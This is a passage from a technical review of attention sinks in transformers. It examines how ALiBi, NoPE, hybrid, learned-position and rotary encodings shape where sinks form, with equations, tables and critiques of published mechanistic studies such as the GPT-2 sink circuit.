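The heat maps do not show how many heads behave this way, but there may be only a few, because GPT-OSS-20B has a near-zero sink rate on ordinary inputs.

The derivation may also explain an older result from *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024), which reports that NoPE and rotary models fail badly on some counting tasks unless the input starts with BOS, and leaves the reason open. A model that gives every copy of a token the same vector cannot distinguish the third copy from the thirtieth. Starting with BOS makes the copies distinguishable, because the BOS token's share of the attention changes as the copies accumulate.

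### ALiBi: which heads can reach the first token

ALiBi seems the scheme least compatible with a sink at the start of a text, but its distance penalty varies greatly between heads. With eight heads, the penalty at a distance of 1,000 tokens is 500 points in the steepest head and about 4 in the gentlest.

The values in the table below are calculated, not measured. They show how far the first token's query–key score must exceed the other tokens' scores before the penalty for the first token to take 90% of the weight, assuming the other tokens all have equal scores before the penalty.

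| Slope | Penalty at distance 63 | Lead needed | Penalty at distance 1,000 | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 1/2 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 500 | 503 |
| 1/4 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 250 | 254 |
| 1/8 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 125 | 129 |
| 1/16 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| 1/32 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 31.3 | 36.9 |
| 1/64 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 22.0 |
| 1/128 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 14.9 |
| 1/256 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 11.6 |

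The required lead grows slightly less than the penalty because ALiBi also weakens most of the first token's competitors. In a 64-token text, heads with the five gentlest slopes need a lead of at most 8.9 points, compared with 6.3 without a penalty. At a distance of 1,000, only heads with the two or three gentlest slopes seem able to reach the required lead. A head with a slope of 1/2 would need a lead of 503 points, so it must do nothing some other way, perhaps by attending to a nearby token with a small value vector.

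Measurements on BLOOM broadly agree. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured each head's average attention to the first position in four BLOOM models and counted the heads where this exceeded half. These heads cluster in a band of high head numbers. The third column of the table below gives the slopes ALiBi's formula assigns to that band.

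| Model | Band, with heads numbered from 0 | Slopes in the band | Share of all heads above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 9 to 15, of 16 | 1/32 to 1/256 | 44% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 9 to 15, of 16 | 1/32 to 1/256 | 36% |
| BLOOM-3B | 20 to 30, of 32 | 1/38 to 1/215 | 38% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 21 to 30, of 32 | 1/45 to 1/215 | 31% |

The band starts at nearly the same slope in all four models, although two of them have twice as many heads per layer. This suggests that the slope matters rather than the head's index itself. Most heads have an average weight either near zero or above 0.8.

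Schallon's explanation is backwards. The paper describes the high-numbered heads as having the steepest penalties, but its table of slopes gives 0.7071 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15. It also treats the first position as free of penalty, although that position has the largest penalty. The sinks are in the heads where ALiBi penalises the first token least, as expected from the arithmetic.

The fit is not perfect. Head 31, which has the gentlest slope, lies outside the band in both larger models. In BLOOM-1.7B, head 5 has a slope of 1/8 but still gave the first position more than half its attention in four of the 18 layers that Schallon examined. Schallon took these measurements on a diagnostic prompt but reports that other prompts gave stable results. A slope of 1/32 subtracts about 31 from the attention score at a distance of 1,000, so the band should narrow in long texts.

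Schallon regards these heads as damaged by ALiBi and tried to repair them in BLOOM-1.7B by resetting and retraining their query, key and value matrices. The number of heads without a sink or other abnormality rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. When the retraining used ordinary web text, perplexity on held-out web text fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but on twelve varied prompts it rose from 21.5 to 29.6. The improvement on web text may come only from extra training on the same kind of text.

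In the six-way comparison, the ALiBi model had about as many sinks as the NoPE model, which is also evidence against blaming ALiBi. ALiBi seems to affect which heads can have a distant sink more than whether the model develops sinks.

### Models without positional encoding

A NoPE model gets positional information only from the causal mask, and even a very small one can develop a sink. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two attention layers, one head per layer and no positional encoding. Each input had 17 tokens, and the item the model needed was equally likely to be anywhere among them.

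In the paper's attention map, the first layer spreads its weight almost evenly. At the last token, all the weights lie between 0.056 and 0.066, where an even split would give 0.059. In the second layer, every later position gives the first token between 60% and 99% of its weight. This is the simplest form of the causal-mask route, in which the first layer creates the difference and the second uses it. There are no MLP blocks between the attention layers, so the sink cannot depend on an MLP amplifying the difference.

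A calculation by Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, helps explain why the first position is so easy to find. They consider an untrained NoPE layer in which heads attend evenly and the tokens' values are unrelated. For positions $s\le t$, the cosine between the attention outputs is then roughly

$$
\cos(s,t)\approx\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}
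$$

Positions 991 and 1,001 have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a head can hardly distinguish them. The similarity is 0.71 between positions 1 and 2, and only 0.03 between positions 1 and 1,001. The mask therefore marks the beginning of a text well, which is all a sink requires, even though it is a poor measure of distance late in the text.

NoPE may slow the formation of sinks. Gelberg and colleagues note that token embeddings start out very similar, so every head in an untrained NoPE model attends almost evenly and gets only a weak signal to change. For heads that attend to the current or previous token, they measured smaller gradients than in a rotary model. They did not test sinks. Any delay had disappeared by the end of Gu and colleagues' training runs, when the NoPE model had slightly more sinks than the rotary one.

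### Models that mix NoPE with other layers

Large models now tend to use NoPE in some layers and rely on the other layers to track word order. The best sink measurement in such a model comes from Jamba, which has 52 billion parameters. Only 4 of its 32 layers use attention, and the rest use Mamba, a recurrent mechanism that carries a running summary along the text. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) lists Jamba among the models whose full-attention layers need no explicit positional encoding.

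Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 88.5% in the first version of Jamba and 87.9% in Jamba-1.5 Mini, close to the 92% of LLaMA2-7B. A large model can therefore have strong sinks even when its attention layers have no positional encoding. However, Jamba's Mamba layers process tokens in order, so it isn't a pure case of NoPE. These layers probably help mark the first position, because their running summary there contains only one token.

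Other hybrids use sliding-window attention for the local layers. Dawes and colleagues show that these layers indirectly give the NoPE layers information about distance. With a window of 64, the outputs at neighbouring positions are averages that share 63 of their 64 tokens, and the overlap shrinks as the positions move apart. NoPE heads can use this similarity to attend more to recent tokens. In the simplified calculation, the effect depends on window size, not text length, so it does not fade in long texts as it does in an all-NoPE model.

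A preference for recent tokens should work against a sink at the start, much as ALiBi's penalty does. Dawes and colleagues also cite Puvvada and colleagues, who trained probes to read a token's absolute position from the residual stream. The probes succeeded in all-NoPE models but failed in hybrids with sliding windows. That failure need not rule out a first-position sink, because a head can recognise the first position without telling position 400 from position 500.

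Liu and colleagues trained models with 376 million to 3 billion parameters, including some that mix rotary and NoPE heads within each layer. A ratio of three rotary heads to one NoPE head worked best in most cases. They describe the NoPE heads as gathering information broadly and often finding the relevant tokens, while the rotary heads concentrate their weight on fewer tokens. Either a sink or attention to the nearest few words would produce that concentration, so the description does not establish which heads have sinks. Measuring the sink rate separately for each kind of head would establish this.

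### The causal mask against distance decay

Wu and colleagues offer a theory of how the mask and the positional scheme interact across layers. They multiply the attention maps of successive layers to find how much of a token's final vector comes from each earlier token. This accumulated weight can differ greatly from the weight in any single head.

In a sequence of three tokens where each token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the third token draws a third of its content from each token after one layer. After two layers, 61% comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third. The first token's share grows because half of the second token's content already comes from the first. Wu and colleagues prove that, without positional encoding, the first token's accumulated share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

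Distance decay pulls the other way. If every layer subtracts $m$ points per token of distance, as ALiBi does, the accumulated weight on a token $x$ places back, after $t+1$ layers, is proportional (up to constant factors) to

$$
\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}
$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to divide a distance $x$ among the layers, and each way incurs the same total penalty. The weight is greatest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With 32 layers, that is 48 tokens back for a slope of 1/2 but about 7,900 for a slope of 1/256. With the gentler slope, the first token therefore accumulates the most weight in any text shorter than about 7,900 tokens, despite the penalty. Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect in the paper's analysis, which considers only its slowest rotation.

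The theory was tested on a task in which the model sees eight labelled items and must give the label of the one that matches a query. In the test, the matching item appears both first and last, with different labels. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy is when the first label is the correct one. These networks have no residual connections, and the decay slope is 0.22.

| Scheme | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
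|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Distance decay | −7.3 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Rotary | −0.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Depth favours the first item under all three schemes, and decay initially favours the last, as the theory predicts. With residual connections, however, the preference for the first item did not grow steadily with depth, and at ten layers it was within 2.4 points of zero under every scheme.

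Wu and colleagues connect their theory to sinks because accumulated weight and sinks both tend to fall on tokens whose information can reach every other position. Consistent with this, when Gu and colleagues let the first five tokens all attend to one another, sinks formed among those five instead of only on the first. But accumulated weight and sinks are separate phenomena. In the three-token example, the first token accumulates 61% although no head gives it more weight than the other tokens it can attend to. The theorem also predicts that accumulated weight will converge on the first token with any sliding window of two or more tokens, whereas Gu and colleagues found that small windows prevent sinks. The theory explains why early tokens have so much influence in deep networks, but a sink also requires heads to learn a key that scores highly against their queries.

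In the six-way comparison, the sink rate was 20.8% with ALiBi and 20.4% with NoPE, even though ALiBi's distance decay might be expected to make sinks less common. The short inputs may explain this, since at 64 tokens five of the eight slopes lower the first token's attention score by less than four points. With inputs of a thousand tokens or more, most ALiBi heads would probably lose their sinks, while the first token in a NoPE head would need only a slightly larger score lead to remain a sink.

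## Learned absolute positions: the sink circuit in GPT-2

GPT2-XL keeps most of its sinks even when a text repeats a single token, which suggests that it recognises the first position by that position's trained vector. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how this works in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They used 100 film reviews, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, each cut to 40 tokens.

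They measured the average attention that position 1 receives from the second half of each text, over all heads in layers 4 to 11. Leaving out the early queries avoids most of the inflation that short contexts cause. The unmodified model scores 0.563, compared with 0.034 for a model that spreads its attention evenly.

### A score term that is the same for every query

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and another to every key. If $x_i$ is the normalised vector at position $i$, its query is $x_iW_Q+b_Q$ and its key is $x_iW_K+b_K$. The score of position $i$ on position $j$ then has four terms:

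$$
\sqrt d\,s_{ij}=(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)+(x_iW_Q)\cdot b_K+b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)+b_Q\cdot b_K
$$

The two terms that contain $b_K$ do not depend on $j$. They change a query's scores on all tokens by the same amount, so they cancel in the softmax. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this and trained GPT-2 small with and without $b_K$. The test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250. (This $b_K$, which GPT-2 adds to every token's key, is not the "key bias" of earlier sections.)

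What remains is a term that compares the two tokens, $(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)$, and a term that depends only on the token receiving the attention:

$$
\Delta_j=b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)
$$

*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already derived this expansion and described the $b_Q$ term as attention based only on the content of the key. Ran-Milo and colleagues call it the source-agnostic shift, because it raises or lowers the attention score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query, as a sink requires. They found that in layers 4 to 11, $\Delta_1$ is far larger than the shift at other positions.

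The shift makes a head attend to the first token by default, and the comparison term can strengthen or override this tendency. This is consistent with the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, which turn heads on and off by adjusting individual queries.

### From a position vector to a large key

To explain why $\Delta_1$ is so large, Ran-Milo and colleagues defined the effective positional encoding. It consists of the position vector $p_i$ plus the first layer's MLP response to that vector alone:

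$$
\text{EPE}_i=p_i+\text{MLP}_1(p_i)
$$

This is an approximation, because the real MLP is nonlinear and receives the position vector mixed with a token embedding. To test it, they computed $x+\text{MLP}_1(x)$ for real tokens with and without the position vector and took the difference. The cosine between this difference and the effective encoding is above 0.99 at position 1, and the median cosine is above 0.82 at every position.

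That test leaves out the first layer's attention and normalisation. With both included, the median cosine at position 1 falls to 0.76, so about 40% of the true signal's squared length lies in other directions. Ran-Milo and colleagues made this comparison only at position 1, because attention at later positions mixes in other tokens. The effective encoding is therefore a fair but inexact approximation of the first position's signal.

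At position 1, the effective encoding is close to zero in most of its 768 coordinates and extremely large in three: 138, 378 and 447. These are the massive activations of GPT-2. Their effect on the score is easiest to see if the shift is written as a sum over coordinates:

$$
\Delta_1=\sum_c x_1[c]\,\big(b_Q\cdot W_K[c]\big)
$$

Here $W_K[c]$ is the row of the key matrix that multiplies coordinate $c$. Each coordinate contributes its value times the dot product of that row with the query bias $b_Q$. In layers 4 to 11, this dot product is much larger in magnitude for the three massive coordinates than for the rest, so these coordinates have both large values and large weights. The key computed from the effective encoding of position 1 points in much the same direction as $b_Q$, which makes their dot product positive, while the keys computed from later positions' encodings point away from $b_Q$.

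*The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 grows to about 3,000 at the first position. When Dial increased it slightly just after normalisation, attention to the first token rose in 99.9% of head-position combinations in layers 4 to 11. From layer 4 onwards, almost all queries had a positive dot product with the key weights for that coordinate.

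The two studies differ on which MLP block produces the large value. Dial attributes the growth to the block in "layer 2", which is probably the third layer because Dial counts positions and heads from 0. Ran-Milo and colleagues emphasise the first block. Both could be right if the first block makes the coordinate stand out and a later one enlarges it. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that later MLP blocks process the position signal in a similar way, but they describe the effect as weaker, which is hard to reconcile with Dial's plots.

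### Breaking the circuit one part at a time

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part of the model at a time and measured attention to position 1 again.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 45% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6% |
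| Swap the raw position directions at the same point | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | nearly 100% |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 | 50% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

Zeroing the token embedding does not remove the sink in GPT-2, so the token itself does not create it. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, the sink almost disappears without BOS.

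Replacing the first position vector with the second leaves position 1 with about half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. This shows that the causal mask alone is not enough to create a sink in GPT-2. The mask still leaves the first token's attention output unmixed, which is enough to create a sink in Llama models but has almost no effect in GPT-2 without the right position vector.

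Removing every position vector leaves more of the sink than replacing only the first position's vector with the second's. This may be because the query biases give lower attention scores to a token with the second position's vector, whereas with no position vectors the causal mask still distinguishes the first position. But GPT-2 never saw inputs without position vectors in training, so its behaviour on them is hard to interpret.

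Ran-Milo and colleagues swapped the processed signals by editing the output of the first MLP block. At position 1, they replaced the component along $\text{EPE}_1$ with one of equal length along $\text{EPE}_2$, and they did the reverse at position 2. Attention to position 1 fell to the level expected if attention were spread evenly. The researchers conclude that the processed signal controls where the sink forms. However, the table reports attention only to position 1, so it does not show how much attention moved to position 2.

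The swap of raw directions makes the same edit to the first MLP block's output, but along $p_1$ and $p_2$, and leaves the position vectors that enter the model unchanged. If that output has only a small component along $p_1$, the edit changes very little, so a result of 99% is unsurprising. The result shows that later layers don't depend on the raw direction in the MLP output. It does not show that the position vectors are unimportant, and when Gu and colleagues exchanged them at the input, the sink moved.

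Skipping the MLP blocks halves the sink, so they contribute to it but can't be its only source. This test disables all twelve blocks, so it is weak evidence about the first one in particular. The two tests on key weights are more specific. Zeroing the weights for three random coordinates has no effect, so the drop to 65% comes from the massive coordinates, not from general damage to the keys.

### Why much of the sink survives

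Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component necessary, which is too strong for the query bias and the massive coordinates. Without the query bias, position 1 still receives about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. They acknowledge that other factors must contribute and leave them to future work.

The share of attention also understates how much of the sink remains, because softmax is not linear. Suppose that all heads were alike and each query could attend to 30 tokens, with equal scores on all but the first. The first token's score would need to exceed the others by 3.6 points to receive 0.563 of the attention, and by 2.3 points to receive 0.251. On this rough calculation, the query bias supplies a little over a third of the 3.6-point lead. Real heads differ, so the average could hide heads that lose their sink entirely and others that hardly change.

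Some of the remainder probably comes from other constant parts of the queries. GPT-2's normalisation adds a learned bias to $x_i$, and $W_Q$ maps this bias to a fixed component of every query, which remains when $b_Q$ is zero.

The tokens' vectors also point in similar directions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared the vectors of random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 in layer 11 of GPT-2. Three coordinates accounted for 81% of that similarity. Multiplying such vectors by $W_Q$ gives queries with a shared component, which can favour the first token's key in the same way as a bias.

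A different explanation may apply to the massive coordinates. Setting their key weights to zero should make the first token's key small and its score close to zero, apart from the terms that cancel. That score can still be the highest if the others are negative. Dial found that the keys of later tokens mostly point away from the direction the queries align with, so negative scores are likely. The first token could therefore remain a sink even with a very small key.

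### One circuit or several

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains attention sinks, because each of these parts is missing from some model that still has sinks. The evidence is strong for two of the three parts. Llama models have strong sinks but no query bias, and sinks also form under the positional schemes that add no position vector to the embedding.

The source they cite for sinks without MLP blocks is weaker. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trained a small attention-only model on a regression task and found that each query came to put nearly all its attention on one token. That token need not be a sink, because each query could be attending to its own token rather than to one they all share. Hong and Lee distinguish their measure from the sink rate for this reason. The attention-only language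 models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained are better evidence, because most of their heads had sinks.

The conclusion therefore holds for the specific parameters involved. At a more general level, GPT-2 and Llama have much in common.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| What distinguishes the first position | Its trained position vector | An attention output unmixed with other tokens |
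| What produces the large values | Early MLP blocks without a gate | The gated MLP block of the second layer |
| Where the values are | Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | Coordinates 1415 and 2533 |
| Why queries match the key | The query bias and a shared component | A shared component only |

Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a model without query biases could get the same effect from a feature that is constant across tokens, because $W_Q$ would turn that feature into a constant part of every query. The alignment between queries and the sink's key in Llama fits this, but they did not test it.

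A model with GPT-2's design can form a sink even without the huge values. Dial trained a version in which a learned vector replaces the first position's state after each MLP block. The values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, yet the first token still drew substantial attention. The learned vectors were sparse after normalisation, so they could still produce a distinctive key. Dial's standard models became unstable during training, so it is hard to tell whether the change also improved the model.

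These differences affect how a sink can be removed from a trained model. Zeroing the query bias more than halves the sink in GPT-2 small but is impossible in Llama, which has no query bias. For GPT-2, the detailed evidence comes from one fully trained checkpoint of the smallest model, on texts of 40 tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues report similar results at other lengths, but they did not track the circuit during training or look for it in larger models. GPT2-XL would be a good next test because it has the same basic design with four times as many layers.

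## Rotary encoding: what the rotation does and does not contribute

Rotary encoding has no trained position vectors like GPT-2's, but it does single out the first position. Model code usually counts positions from 0, so the first token's rotation angle is zero and its key is unchanged. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that this makes the first token a sink.

A rotation by zero is the identity matrix. On one account, this gives the first token a computational advantage because queries stay better aligned with its unrotated key than with other keys, and training builds on this advantage.

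The trouble is that rotary scores depend only on the offset between two positions. Suppose the numbering started at some other value $c$ instead of 0. The score of position $i$ on position $j$ would be

$$
(R_{i+c}\,q_i)\cdot(R_{j+c}\,k_j)=q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j
$$

and $c$ drops out. If $c$ were 1,000, the first token's key would turn by 1,000 radians in the fastest pair of coordinates instead of zero. Yet every attention weight in the model would stay the same, apart from rounding errors. Renumbering the positions removes the identity rotation without changing anything else, so the identity rotation can't be the cause of the sink.

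### Giving the first key another rotation

Kiya and colleagues tested the claim on trained models. They rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position and changed nothing else. The texts had 64 tokens and no BOS token.

| Model | Sink rate, normal | Sink rate, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% |
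| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The sink rate barely changed in the four models that already had a sink. It rose in Mistral, whereas the claim predicts a fall, but the rise is hard to interpret because Mistral has almost no sink without BOS.

Kiya and colleagues changed only the key side, and they acknowledge that rotation could still contribute through the queries. The change was also small, at most 63 positions. In Llama-2-7B, 35 of the 64 coordinate pairs turn by less than one radian over that distance, so the test substantially changed the fast pairs but barely changed the slow ones. The result is good evidence against the identity rotation as an explanation for the sink, but it leaves open whether a sink needs slow rotation.

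### Sinks as reference points

The identity-rotation claim is part of a broader theory. Transformers compare vectors by their angles, and Ruscio and colleagues argue that a model needs fixed reference points to keep those angles comparable. On this view, sinks are these reference points, and the positional encoding determines how they are arranged.

| Arrangement | Positional scheme | Models | Reference points |
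|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Standard rotary | Llama 3, Mistral v0.1, Gemma | The first token |
| Distributed | Rotary with rescaled angles | Qwen2.5, Phi-2 | Several tokens with 10–15% of attention each |
| Bidirectional | Absolute | BERT, XLM-RoBERTa | The first and last tokens |

Llama-3.2-3B had 120 heads that specialised in a single token, which was always the start of the text. Qwen2.5-7B had only seven such heads, and these mostly favoured the comma.

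The models differ in more than their positional schemes, though. Llama starts its input with a BOS token, and Qwen2.5 does not. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have no causal mask, and their inputs have a marker at each end. GPT-2 also uses absolute encoding, but it has a causal mask, and its sink is on the first token alone. This suggests that the missing mask and the markers explain the pattern in BERT and XLM-RoBERTa better than the encoding does.

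The distributed arrangement is also less distinct than it appears in the table. Ruscio and colleagues counted an average of 1.23 reference tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 1.00 in Llama-3.2-3B. Rescaling the angles can't remove the first token's identity rotation, because its angle is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

The general idea of a reference point is harder to test. The no-op account also predicts a fixed vector that every head can attend to, so finding one doesn't favour either theory.

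### When BOS moves

A year later, in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, the same three researchers (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) moved BOS from the first position to the ninth. The head that attended to BOS most gave it an average of 92% of its attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 94% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. A key at the ninth position does not have an identity rotation, so this result is further evidence against their earlier claim.

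The 2026 paper concludes that a sink is anchored to a token and not to a position. It reports that replacing BOS with a random uncommon token suppresses the sink in Llama-3.2-1B, leaving less than 5% of attention on the first position. Other results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. When Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with a later word, the first position of Llama-3.2-3B remained a strong sink. In the 2026 paper, the first position of Llama-3.2-1B kept 59% of attention after BOS had moved away, and Qwen2.5-3B, which has no BOS, had a head that put all its attention there. For Mistral, the paper gives only an upper limit of 40% with the random token, which doesn't show a drop from the 27% it reports with BOS in place.

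Ruscio and colleagues also asked how rotary models get information about absolute position. They fitted each head's scores with a free value for every offset, then measured how much adding the two absolute positions improved the fit. Replacing every rotation with the identity made this dependence on absolute position two to three times stronger. Removing the causal mask cut it to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Both changes put a trained model in conditions it was not trained for, but the results suggest that the mask supplies most of the information about absolute position and that rotation partly hides it.

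They attribute the causal mask's effect to the softmax denominator, which sums more terms at later positions. But a layer computes its attention scores before applying the softmax, so only the denominators in earlier layers could affect those scores, through what those layers wrote to the residual stream.

### A match that has to hold at every distance

Rotation does constrain how a sink can work. A sink has to score well whether the query is ten tokens away or ten thousand, while rotation keeps changing the angle between query and key. One pair of coordinates contributes

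$$
\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos(\varphi-\theta p)
$$

to the dot product. Here $p$ is the distance in tokens, $\theta$ is the pair's angle per token, and $\varphi$ is the angle from query to key before rotation, measured anticlockwise.

In a head of dimension 128, the rotation speed falls from one pair to the next at a rate set by the base, usually 10,000. Over 1,000 tokens, the fastest pair turns by 1,000 radians, or about 159 full turns. A key that matches the query in this pair at one distance points almost the opposite way three tokens further on. The slowest pair turns by only 0.12 radians over the same 1,000 tokens, so a perfect match keeps 99% of its strength. A sink that must work at every distance can therefore rely only on the slow pairs.

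Even these fail eventually. The table shows the slowest pair for two bases and the cosine for a key that matches perfectly at distance zero.

| Distance | Turn, base 10,000 | Cosine | Turn, base 500,000 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 8,192 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 3.78 | −0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 131,072 | 15.14 | −0.84 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

A sink can also avoid the problem by having a very short key, which keeps its score close to zero at every distance. This works only if ordinary tokens score below zero at every distance, which again requires slow pairs.

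### High-norm bands in queries and keys

Trained models do concentrate the length of their queries and keys in the slow pairs. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measured the average length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, which limits how much the pair can add to the score. The slow pairs were by far the longest in nearly every layer, and in individual heads they formed narrow bands of high norm. Value vectors, which the encoding does not rotate, had no such pattern. The fast pairs were long mainly in heads that attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous token.

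One of these bands produces a sink in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, which attends to BOS unless the previous token is an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues traced the sink to pair 119 of 128, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. In that pair, all ordinary queries are close to (−4.1, 11.3) and all ordinary keys are close to (11.2, −3.5), so their dot product is about −85. The BOS key is close to (−2.5, 1.3). It is about a quarter as long as ordinary keys, but it points in roughly the same direction as the queries, so its dot product with them is about +25.

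These vectors also make it possible to calculate what happens as the distance grows.

| Distance | Contribution for BOS | Contribution for an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | −85 |
| 4,000 | 34 | −140 |
| 8,000 | 21 | −106 |
| 12,000 | −5 | −4 |
| 16,000 | −28 | 101 |

Within Gemma's context length of about 8,000 tokens, BOS keeps a lead of at least 6.6 points after the usual division by $\sqrt d = 16$. The lead over equally distant tokens is gone by 12,000 tokens, and at 16,000 this pair gives higher scores to distant ordinary tokens than to BOS. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair must fail in this way if the text is long enough.

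Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, derived the conditions under which a pair can hold ordinary tokens down across a whole context of length $P$:

$$
\theta<\frac{2\pi}{P},\qquad \varphi>\pi+\frac{P\,\theta}{2}
$$

The pair must not complete a full turn, and its starting angle must leave room for the turn it makes. Gemma's pair meets both conditions. Its starting angle is 4.06 radians, just above the required minimum of 3.96.

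In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between 92% and 100% of the unusually long key pairs were slow enough to meet the limit on $\theta$, compared with only about 30% of all pairs. Jonasson also examined one Phi-1 head on a text of more than 800 tokens. In its dominant slow pair, only the keys of the head's two sinks, the end-of-text marker at the first position and the first line break, had a positive dot product with the average query. This single detailed example agrees closely with the Gemma one.

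### Texts longer than the training length

If sinks depend on slow pairs, they should start to fail when a text is long enough for those pairs to rotate too far. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why rotary models break down beyond their training length. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B, a head's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, and the two clusters point in roughly opposite directions. Most scores are therefore negative, and the sink, whose key lies near the origin, receives the most attention with a score of about zero.

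Rotation spreads out the clusters of queries and keys. The average cosine between queries and keys stays negative within the training length but begins to rise beyond it, and in one Llama 3 head the clusters overlapped almost completely at 65,536 tokens. Without rotation, the clusters mostly kept their shape at every length. The rise beyond the training length is consistent with a failure of the sink, but heads that use slowly rotating pairs to match content would also start to fail at that length, so the sink may not be the only cause.

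Several methods for extending a model's context slow the rotation down. Wertheimer and colleagues describe position interpolation, which squeezes the positions of a long text into the trained range, and later methods such as YaRN, which rescale fast and slow pairs differently. With a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, nine of the 64 pairs make less than a quarter turn over 4,096 tokens, but none turns that little over 131,072 tokens. Raising the base to 500,000, the value Llama 3 was trained with, brings the number at 131,072 tokens to eight.

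Another option is to leave some coordinates unrotated, because a query-key match in those coordinates does not depend on distance. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models with the slowest quarter of the coordinate pairs unrotated. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44, at a context length of 8,192. Wertheimer and colleagues went further, rotating part of each head quickly and leaving the rest unrotated. They report that models with one and three billion parameters handled longer inputs better with this design than with earlier methods that need no extra training.

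*WavePrune* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops each pair's contribution beyond the distance at which the pair completes its first full turn. At a distance of 32,000 tokens, this leaves only the 24 slowest of Qwen3-8B's 64 pairs. Scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, still rose in four of five models, from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B. This suggests that distant sinks don't need the fast pairs, since removing them would otherwise probably have lowered scores sharply. The evidence is indirect because HELMET measures performance, not attention to the first token.

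### Why repeats pass for the first token

When asked to repeat one word many times, some models eventually stop and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the circuit that creates the sink.

In Llama-2-7B, a token's query and key in the first attention layer are nearly at right angles, so a token tends to attend to tokens other than itself. The first token can attend only to itself, and its state after this layer is so distinctive that hidden unit 912 in the first MLP block alone perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. Units 7890 and 10411 in the next MLP block respond to this difference and write the massive activations.

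A long run of copies defeats the first step. A late copy attends mostly to other copies, which all have the same value vector, so its attention output is almost unmixed, like the first token's. Yona and colleagues prove that the two become indistinguishable. With $k$ other tokens in front of $n$ copies, the gap after the first attention layer between the last copy and the same token on its own is at most

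$$
\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}
$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value vector and $\delta$ limits how much the scores can differ. The gap shrinks because softmax can give each of the tokens in front at most $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight. With ten tokens in front and even attention, their combined share at the thousandth copy is 1%. If they score three points higher than the copies, it is still 17%, which may be why the failure takes so many repeats.

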